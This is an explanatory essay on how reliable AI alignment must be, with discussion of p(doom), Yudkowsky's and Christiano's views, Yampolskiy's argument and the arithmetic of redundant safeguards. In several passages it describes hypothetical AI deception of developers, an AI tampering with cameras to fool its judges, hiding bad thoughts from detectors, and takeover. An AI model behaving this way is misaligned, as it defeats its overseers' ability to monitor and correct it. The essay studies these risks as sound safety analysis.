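# How reliable AI alignment must be, and how far effort can change the chance of survival

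## Three questions about reliability

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even in situations it was not trained for. Much of the field's concern is about future systems more capable than people. If such a system pursued something else, people might be unable to stop it, and it could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Researchers disagree about whether alignment can succeed and how complete that success must be.

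Newcomers to the subject soon hear the argument that alignment would have to be perfect, because a single lapse by a superintelligent system (one far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task) could be fatal. They also hear the reply that engineers have never built anything perfect, which leads some to ask why anyone should try.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper on the difficulty of verifying AI systems, takes a position close to the premise. It predicts that society will tolerate at most one failure in a billion from high-impact systems, and argues that nobody can feasibly check that a sufficiently complex system meets that standard. But the paper assumes the billion-to-one figure, based on fields such as aviation, and even that figure falls short of perfection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists, reject the premise outright. The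 online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page titled *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, which says that a carefully made AI could in principle have some tolerance for error, though a "partially aligned" one would still probably be catastrophic.

The exchange mixes up three questions:

- How reliable must an AI system be for running it to be safe?
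- How likely must success be for alignment research to be worth its cost?
- How likely is humanity to survive?

People who say "It would have to be perfect" are making a claim about a system's safety, while those who ask "Why try?" are questioning the value of research, usually because of an unstated guess about the chance of survival.

### Why the answers come apart

Suppose a research programme costs ten billion dollars and has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. On average it saves 80 million lives, at $125 each, which is very cheap by the standards of public health. Now suppose a company wants to run a system that has a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. On average, running it costs 80 million lives, and it is hard to think of a product that would justify that. The probability is 1% both times. In one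 case people stake ten billion dollars on a long shot, and in the other they stake everybody. (The sums take averages as a fair guide to such lopsided gambles, which not everyone grants.)

Older industries set limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. These limits are strict, but they all allow some risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, arguing that some risk will remain after every available safety measure, and that people should accept it only if it is limited and justified, and if they can still revise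 their assessment of it.

The way safety engineers assess hazards may explain why talk about AI still drifts from "very reliable" to "perfect". They usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a frontier AI system is safe, observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Taken literally, this means that a one-in-a-billion risk is as bad as a one-in-ten risk, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, and only perfect reliability is acceptable. If the severity is finite, however large, some small probability is tolerable.

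Even if the risk from AI is low enough to justify building it, spending a great deal to reduce that risk can still be worthwhile, as two works by the economist Charles Jones show. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time chance of AI killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the cutoff is as high as 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the cutoff falls to 2% or less, though it rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if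 future generations are given no weight.

A forecast of survival doesn't settle whether to fund alignment research or whether to build AI. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he knows of no argument strong enough to make him expect catastrophic misalignment by default. But he finds it plausible, and he thinks that is enough to justify a significant effort to avert it. So someone can be fairly hopeful about survival and still firmly support the research. People can also make alarming forecasts and still decide to build AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) remarked that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10–25% while their companies continued developing AI. A funder needs to know how much the research would change the probability of catastrophe, which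 can't be inferred from the probability itself.

### Chance of success and reliability

Percentages cause trouble here because people attach them to different things. A person's *chance of success* is their probability that alignment will work well enough for humanity to survive. A system's *reliability* is how often it behaves as intended under the conditions in which people tested it. (*Robustness* is a further property: how well the good behaviour holds up when conditions differ from those of the tests.)

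The first case is a 90% chance that alignment works fully, which measures uncertainty about a single fact. For example, a laboratory might train a system by a method that depends on the assumption that the goals a model displays in training are its real goals, and its researchers might be 90% confident in that assumption. If it is true, every copy of the system behaves as intended on every task. If it is false, every copy has the wrong goals, and running more copies will not average out the error.

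Alignment might instead work in 90% of cases. For example, a company's coding agent might stay within its instructions on nine tasks out of ten, and on the tenth delete files that the user had put off limits. This agent is certain to fail sometimes, and at a thousand tasks a day, the company should expect about a hundred violations a day. The agent may still be worth using if each violation is small and reversible, but 90% reliability is far too low if any one violation could be catastrophic.

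Neither number can be inferred from the other. A system can score very well in tests while its makers' chance of success stays low, because the tests cover weak systems in safe settings, which are not where the danger lies. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes this point when it says that an AI could act nicely 95 percent of the time, now or in the near future, for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome. Low reliability does not imply a low chance of survival either, since people can survive many unreliable machines if they catch the errors and repair the damage.

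Average test performance can mislead, because a system with an excellent average may still make a few extreme errors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI work, which tries to raise average performance, with alignment work, which has to find the worst failures. "It works in 90% of cases" therefore leaves out what happens in the other 10%, which matters most for safety.

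### What p(doom) measures

People usually express pessimism about AI as p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause "doom". In its broad sense, doom means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and published values range from below 0.01% to 99.99%. P(doom) and the chance of solving alignment need not add up to 100%, because humanity might survive without solving alignment if nobody ever builds a dangerous system.

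People disagree about which outcomes count as doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, reports that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 answers on the definition did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small to show how the term is generally used, but it does show that the broad sense cannot be assumed even among people who choose to discuss the subject.

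Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts it as one useful concept but says it does not cover every case of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader definition of existential risk also includes the drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Under this definition, a future in which people live on comfortably in the Solar System while AIs take the rest of the reachable universe could count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would not call it doom. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore claims that a 20% probability of doom is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe.

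The confusion has practical effects. A comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines a dialogue between Alice and Bob, who both think it very likely that humans will lose control to AI without being killed. Alice counts that as doom and puts her p(doom) at 90%. Bob counts only killing, gives 5%, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. They seem to disagree even though they expect the same future. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people may also give the same number when one has extinction in mind and the other a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies, and that preventing these plausibly takes different measures.

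An estimate's dates and conditions matter as much as the outcome it covers. King distinguishes the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the probability that it does so over 80 to 200 years, and the probability of dying soon after superintelligence arrives, given that it arrives. Someone who thinks that today's methods will never produce human-level AI, but that whatever eventually does will be hard to align, could give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or definitions of the outcome cannot be combined directly.

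### Forecasts with and without future effort

The condition that matters most in deciding whether to try is how much safety work a forecast is based on. Some forecasts account for the work that people will probably do. Others describe what would happen if people did none, or no more than they do now.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 30% with no further safety work and 20% with the work she expects. The difference of ten percentage points is her estimate of what the work achieves. Someone who hears only "20%" may wrongly conclude that the danger is modest and the researchers can stop, when her estimate would be 30% if they all did.

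In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists" (people who give great weight to the far future). The estimate covers only extinction, and only by that route, so it should not be read as a p(doom) of 10%. It excludes additional work by longtermists but includes whatever everyone else would do. It was also his estimate before he took other researchers' opinions into account.

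Yudkowsky has criticized p(doom) on similar grounds. A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, reproduces his objections, the first of which is that people should want "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given a particular course of action. The post itself proposes separating at least two numbers: the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and the probability all things considered. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number may greatly overstate the danger, and that listeners will mistake it for a prediction. The objection is fair, and it applies to any forecast that holds effort fixed. Such a forecast is useful for judging the value of effort, as long as nobody quotes it as a prediction.

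The same post describes a survey that Rob Bensinger sent in 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would lose most of its value because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He also asked how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. A catastrophe that no amount of research could have prevented counts only under the second question, so respondents could at least indicate that the danger is large and that research can do little about it.

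A risk estimate can fall because people reduced the risk or because they learned that it was lower all along. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, illustrates this with climate change. People reduced the risk by acting to keep emissions lower than they would have been under business as usual. Evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared also lowers the estimate, but it doesn't change the risk itself. Someone's p(doom) could fall for either reason, and safety work deserves credit only if it reduced the risk.

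### Odds and log odds

Arguments about small chances of success often use odds instead of percentages. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 90% chance gives odds of 9 to 1, or 9, and a 1% chance gives odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.01.

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 the unit is the *bit*, and adding one bit doubles the odds. Log odds are zero when the odds are even (1 to 1), positive when they are better than even, and negative when they are worse.

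| Chance of success | Odds of success | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 1.98% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.17 | 94.7% |

The log-odds scale suits evidence because an observation that is twice as likely if alignment succeeds as if it fails doubles the odds of success, adding one bit whatever the odds were before. The scale also spreads out percentages near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 90% takes 3.17 bits, while going from 90% to 99% takes 3.46, even though the second step is only nine percentage points.

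This helps with a common complaint about p(doom). One commenter on King's post argued that such guesses are reliable only to within a factor of ten, so any guess is compatible with anything from 0% to 100%. Another replied that the factor of ten should apply on a scale suited to probabilities, where a guess of 10% covers roughly 1% to 50%. Calculating with odds gives about that range. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A tenth of that is 1 to 90, or 1.1%, and ten times it is 10 to 9, or 53%. The range is very wide, but it excludes near-certain doom.

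Log odds are prominent in this debate because of Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", published on April Fools' Day, which treats the chance of survival as remote. He has since said that the essay was about fighting for changes in log odds and never tried to give an absolute number. But measuring progress in log odds can make an effort look more effective than it is. As the last column of the table shows, one bit adds less than one percentage point of survival to someone who starts at 1%, and almost seventeen points to someone who starts at 50%. Under the so-called logistic success curve, each equal step of progress in alignment multiplies the odds by the same factor. Whether this is true is an empirical question that the definition of log odds doesn't settle.

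## Whether pessimists demand perfect alignment

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) contains the fullest denial that pessimists want perfection. It lists 43 points on why Yudkowsky expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to match or outdo people at most intellectual work) to kill everyone. Before the list, he explains that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is not asking for a proof that an AI is aligned, or for an AI that shares exact human values. He also doesn't expect the AI to settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and he doesn't require certainty that it won't kill everyone.

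The bar he does set is very low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some "pivotal" feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives, regardless of the method used.

Yudkowsky would accept a 50% risk, far more than aviation's one-in-a-billion standard allows, because he thinks the alternative is near-certain death. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A weak, harmless AI would not stop them, so he wants one strong enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example of the power required is an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate doing this. Someone who doubts that the alternative is near-certain death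 has no reason to accept the 50% risk.

In the preamble, Yudkowsky also claims that most of the difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everybody below near-certainty, and that "only slightly more effort" would then probably bring it under 5%. He thinks alignment is possible and that people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. If they had a textbook from a century in the future with the simple ideas that turned out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, has since republished the list with these claims intact.

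### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks the alignment problem is solvable but that people will probably die anyway, because they have to solve it by what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Until then, researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but if the AI is misaligned on the critical try, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He places "practically all" of the danger here. He thinks that if people could go back four years each time an AGI destroyed everything, they would work out within a century which ideas worked.

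Developers also have a deadline, because competitors are catching up. Yudkowsky says that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons why experience with weaker systems may not make the first try much less risky. Developers can't train an AI by letting it attempt a real takeover and then penalising it, so good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. A weaker AI may also have no real option of overpowering its makers, so its behaviour may not show what a stronger AI would do. If deliberate deception of the programmers appears about midway through the sequence of problems that superintelligence brings, about half of the other problems will first appear after it, when the AI may already be concealing things. Researchers could try to provoke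 these later problems early, but they would have to foresee which ones matter, reproduce them faithfully in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on stronger systems.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is also worried about AI takeover, accepts that there will be a first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding the inside of AI systems that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions to answer. But nothing forces them to do this work, since companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. He concludes that having one critical try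 makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but doesn't make the science so much harder.

The charge that the text conflates the claims is not quite fair, since it says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems. The disagreement is over how much of that information will still apply to more powerful ones. Yudkowsky expects abrupt gains in capability that break many safeguards at once. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so that they never have to survive a single large jump.

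Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about deception for similar reasons. Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the problems it hides hardly change the overall odds, because failing to solve deception would be fatal anyway and solving it would let researchers see and study the remaining problems. This works if researchers solve deception while AI systems are still too weak to do irreversible damage, and can tell that they have solved it. The second condition is harder to meet. Yudkowsky warns that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so a failed solution could look like a successful one.

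### Whether the difficulty ends with the first survivors

Yudkowsky gives no argument for "only slightly more effort". The claim would be true if most failures came from one missing insight. He compares alignment to the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers used a function called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. They later got far better results with a much simpler function, the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If alignment is like this, extra care with the wrong method would achieve almost nothing, but once researchers found the right method, the risk would fall steeply and ordinary engineering could take it below 5%.

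The claim would be false if alignment required solving many separate problems and each solution might fail. Suppose there are ten such problems, the solutions fail independently, and any one failure kills everyone. The table shows how reliable each solution must be for a given chance of survival.

| Chance of survival | Chance that each solution works | Chance that each solution fails |
|---|---|---|
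| 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Raising the chance of survival from near zero to 10% requires cutting each failure rate by a factor of about 2.4, and raising it from there to 95% requires cutting each rate by a further factor of 40. If every halving of a failure rate takes the same effort, about four-fifths of the effort comes after the point where Yudkowsky says the difficulty is nearly over.

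The existence of ten problems does not by itself refute him. If any unsolved problem were certain to be fatal and solved problems caused no more trouble, survival would be impossible until researchers had solved all ten, and then the danger would be gone. The later work takes long only if solutions are uncertain or imperfect, as they usually are in engineering.

Yudkowsky's list leaves it unclear whether alignment requires solving a few problems or many. The ReLU comparison suggests a single missing idea, or very few. But Yudkowsky also says that people have to get "a bunch of key stuff" right on the first try, with no authority to tell them what is key. Christiano counts about twenty technical difficulties in the list and at least ten of the same kind in a report from his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. About half of those ten overlap with the list, which leaves roughly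 25 in total, though they may not be independent. Several of Christiano's examples arise because people judge an AI's work by what they can observe, and a capable AI can learn to satisfy the observers without doing what they want. Solving that problem would address a good part of the list.

So "slightly more effort" is a conjecture about the structure of the problem. If it is wrong, developers could have systems with a 40% chance of killing everyone and still have most of their work to do. Even then, Yudkowsky would not be asking for perfection, since a 5% risk is well above zero.

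### A modest target and a strict method

Readers may think Yudkowsky demands perfection because he is much stricter about methods than about results. He takes his standard for methods from computer security. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, blamed the poor security of voting machines, medical devices and payment cards on designers who were so busy making their products work that they didn't notice how the products might fail.

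Yudkowsky developed this idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. It includes an example of how excellent test results can be nearly worthless as evidence that a program is robust. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs. If 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave, someone testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one quickly.

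The dialogue then describes two ways to protect a computer's file of passwords. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. She could then encrypt that key and hide another, and so on until she had seven. But an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will get the other five the same way. This is a shared failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Someone with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against but can't turn back into the password. The system then no longer depends on the file staying secret, though hiding the file is still sensible as a second line of defence.

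According to *Security Mindset*, a LessWrong reference page, a good argument that a system is secure makes as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and concludes with a meaningful guarantee. Even a modest target of 50% calls for this standard. If a safety argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 35%. With three such assumptions, the chance is 73%.

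Yudkowsky applies the standard to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When told that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he replied that the designers shouldn't have to guess. He said the system should instead measure its own improvement and, if that exceeds a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. The measurement and suspension still have to work, but the designers no longer need to assume anything about how fast the AI will improve.

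None of this amounts to perfection, even in computer security. The professional in the dialogue says that hashing passwords doesn't make a system absolutely secure. *Security Principles*, a chapter in the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, says that security is often a matter of weighing costs against benefits. It also recommends "conservative design", which means judging a system by its worst plausible failure, under assumptions that favour the attacker. A designer can follow this rule and still decide that a particular protection costs too much.

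How strict developers should be depends on what happens after a failure. A security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) says that if a program destroys nothing important when it fails, its makers are probably right to fix bugs as they appear. For a new and complicated system that must withstand attack, she would mostly advise planning what to do after the first try fails. That advice is useless for the first critical try with AI. Strictness also takes time. Her "very, very optimistic" minimum is two extra years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and that is a long delay for a developer whose competitors are close behind.

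The comparison with security is weaker because an attacker looks for flaws on purpose, while AI training involves no such intent. Yudkowsky answers that the danger comes from optimisation, with or without an enemy, because any process that searches hard for particular results can find the rare cases that the designers missed. That is plausible for training that rewards whatever looks good to human judges, but it is a weaker reason to assume that every gap in the designers' knowledge will be exploited.

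Christiano also applies a strict test, though he doesn't share Yudkowsky's pessimism. He looks for training methods that avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. For each method he proposes, he tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails. If he succeeds, he changes the method or looks for another. For example, developers might train an AI to choose plans whose predicted results look good to people on video. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people judging it, and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that people see a pleasing fiction. He doesn't claim that this is certain to happen, but he rejects the method because it could.

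Rejecting any alignment method that has a plausible failure story is quick, because thinking of one failure takes less time than finding out how a real system usually behaves. A method that survives this test should also work however AI develops. But finding one may be impossible, and Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of doing so. If he succeeded, he would expect to have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the method, but not a proof of safety, and much practical work would remain.

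He doesn't think survival depends on this search succeeding. His research prepares for cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he expects much of the chance of survival to come from easier worlds. He also doubts that surviving worlds have the kind of written plan Yudkowsky says they would have had decades earlier, though he agrees that a clearer plan would help if the problem proves severe and arrives quickly.

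### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that moderate measures and some luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He called this "success without dignity", a play on Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if the groups working on existential risk from AI hardly grow in size or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. He grants that his picture lacks the security mindset and that people will easily find ways for it to fail.

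His first condition is that developers manage to align AI systems of roughly human ability. He thinks this could turn out to be anything from trivial to fiendishly hard. It would be easier if:

- human judges rarely reward deception by mistake;
- "do what the supervisor hopes for" is a natural lesson for an AI to draw from its training;
- developers supervise the steps an AI takes as well as the final result;
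- capable AI systems don't automatically form ambitious goals of their own.

Developers could improve their chances with measures already known in 2023, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others, testing systems with deliberately hostile inputs, and training on a model's internal states. Karnofsky also took some comfort from how little reinforcement learning the best models of the time had received, though he guessed that training based on final results would grow. It has grown, especially for mathematics and programming, so this reason for comfort now looks weaker.

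The second condition is that people then keep dangerous AI rare. Aligned systems would need to outnumber misaligned ones for long enough to change the situation. They might help find a cheap alignment method that also works on stronger systems, demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments impose standards and monitoring, or make computers secure enough to contain even very capable AIs.

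Karnofsky considers three main objections to his plan: AI may shoot past human ability before anyone has aligned human-level systems, human-level ability may come with ambitious, misaligned goals, and a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely. If they were independent and each 49% likely, the chance that all three were wrong would be 13%, close to his figure of more than 10%. This is only a rough check, because the objections may be related and his plan could fail for other reasons.

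Karnofsky expects the world's handling of AI to look terrible up close, with unreliable safeguards and rules that companies can game. But he compares this to a bednet with gaping holes, which may still protect the person sleeping under it from malaria. Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence, unlike a mosquito, looks for the holes. Karnofsky's case therefore depends on a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment but still too weak to defeat everyone. Christiano thinks AI will be able to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks any AI able to change the situation decisively would already be able to kill everyone, so the first such system would also be the first critical try.

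## How small failure rates add up, and what redundancy can do

An AI that gets through the first critical try still has to behave well every day after that, which gives pessimists another argument. Suppose AI has a probability *r* of causing an irreversible catastrophe each year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *r*. If the risk stays the same, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

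A risk of 1% a year leaves humanity about a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 90% over a century but 37% over a thousand years. Cutting the yearly risk by a factor of ten makes humanity's expected survival time roughly ten times as long. But if one failure is fatal, exposure never ends, and the risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, catastrophe will eventually happen.

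### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a prominent proponent of this argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy answers that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers may do a good job with the next few models, but the systems will keep improving, start to modify themselves and encounter malicious people. He adds that extinction allows no second chance, unlike a hacked account, which can be given a new password. He compares the task to writing the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, then keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

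*Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper on differences of opinion about AI risk, breaks Yampolskiy's case into eight premises. One, which he leaves implicit, is that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. Another is that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, can approach certainty but never reach it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his maxim, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." It adds that a single bug would void any safety guarantee, and that bugs can appear after the design is finished, for example through a short circuit.

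These premises support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but they don't show that catastrophe is nearly certain. Knowing that a flywheel can't spin forever doesn't tell anyone whether it will stop in a minute or a month. Catastrophe is nearly certain only if the yearly risk also stays above some minimum greater than zero, and the comparison with software holds only if the bugs are fatal.

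Yampolskiy's own explanation of his 99% odds of human extinction fits this reading. When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked whether he had changed those odds, he replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the nines don't correspond to properties of any model. Averaging his 99% with other people's forecasts would therefore be a mistake.

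He does have a reason to expect the risk to stay high. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that defenders can keep up for a while, but the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He is claiming that the risk rises as AI becomes more capable. If that is true, catastrophe is likely within a fairly short time and the argument about eternity adds little, but if it is false, that argument loses its main support.

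Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with AI development limited to narrow tools such as programs that predict how proteins fold. But the same arithmetic applies to the ban. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks it and builds superintelligence, the ban has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Governments might catch violations early and restore the ban, but then it relies on people recovering from failures, which they can't do with AI according to the argument.

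### When the yearly risk changes

The chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero if the yearly risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% a year in the first decade, 0.5% a year in the second, and continues to halve every decade. The yearly risks over all future years add up to 20%, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 82%. Seven-eighths of that 20% comes in the first thirty years.

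| Yearly risk | Survival after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% throughout | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | 73% | under 0.001% | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for the argument. Over a century, a world that starts with ten times the risk but keeps reducing it does far better than one that starts out quite safe but lets the risk grow.

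The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Risks can fall every year and still not meet this condition. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero. But it falls so slowly that the chance of lasting a million years is still about 87%, so the limit is of very little use for judging survival over any period that people plan for.

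A constant yearly risk can also be the wrong way to read a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the world's AI systems are fully aligned, and thinks that if they aren't, the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year. Her risk for the first year is 1%. But her chance of surviving a century is about 90%, not 37%, because most of her uncertainty is about a single fact that doesn't change from year to year. After ten safe years, she should lower her probability of misalignment from 10% to about 4%, and her yearly risk to about 0.4%, even though nobody has made anything safer. (This assumes that a misaligned AI is equally dangerous every year. If it would behave well until it was strong enough to win, ten safe years would be much weaker evidence.)

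So nobody should raise a one-year estimate to the hundredth power without checking where it came from. Separately, the real risk could fall over time, since developers might learn from early failures or use aligned systems to guard against misaligned ones, but more capable systems and more companies running them would push it up.

### Failures that people survive

The argument so far has covered only fatal failures, but most failures of most systems are not fatal. If the world's AI systems have ten serious failures a year, and one in ten thousand such failures is fatal, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. Developers could halve that risk by making failures half as common or half as likely to be fatal.

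*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a model in which a system can be working properly, in error, stopped in a safe state, or causing loss. Safety engineers try to prevent errors and to correct any that occur before anyone notices. If that fails, they want the system to stop safely, and they want a plan for recovering from the damage if it doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls, advise AI developers to work on all of these, not just on keeping the system working properly.

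Yampolskiy answers that damage grows with capability. Present systems can do only limited harm when they fail, but a system able to affect all of humanity could do harm on that scale. That describes a powerful system's worst failure, and such a system can also fail in minor ways, such as giving someone a wrong train time. His answer is stronger when the failure is a misaligned goal because, unlike a broken pump, a capable AI with a goal its makers would forbid has a reason to prevent them from recovering.

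Recovery also requires people to notice the failure. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), which gives the engineer's own views rather than MIRI's. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until he needs it. Emergency equipment often has hidden failures because people rarely use it. Suppose a backup valve has a 10% chance each year of breaking unnoticed. If engineers inspect it every year and repair any fault, the chance that it works stays at or above 90%. If nobody inspects it for ten years, that chance falls to about 35%.

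Like Yudkowsky, the engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to hide its deception. Developers would then lose the warning that a visible failure gives them.

The engineer mostly doubts that people could limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence, and so focuses on never building one. Anyone who shares that view will find survivable failures reassuring only while AI systems are less capable than a superintelligence.

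### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers usually combine several safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures will get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from a single cause that affects all three. This cause is present in 5% of cases, and all three safeguards then miss the failure. In the other 95%, they almost never all miss it. The three safeguards together therefore miss about 5% of failures, fifty times as many as in the first calculation.

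Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps. With ten of them, the total failure rate is still 5%. Adding a different kind of safeguard often helps more, even if it is less effective on its own. For example, a fourth safeguard that misses 40% of failures, far more than the others miss, would bring the total down to 2% if the shared cause didn't affect it. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would bring the total down to 2.5%.

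Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that combining independently developed components makes a system more reliable, but they say the gain is hard to estimate because engineers can't simply assume that the components will fail independently. A system with three safeguards may be very safe, but its makers can't claim the 0.1% figure. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe guards, which are simple, thoroughly checked components that monitor a complicated one while it runs. Guards are useful where checking a result is easier than producing it.

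### Which alignment techniques fail together

Whether redundancy can work for AI depends on how often different alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, believe they are the first to study this question in its own right. They note that ten independent techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together. If all ten always failed under the same conditions, that chance would be 10%, and developers would do better with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

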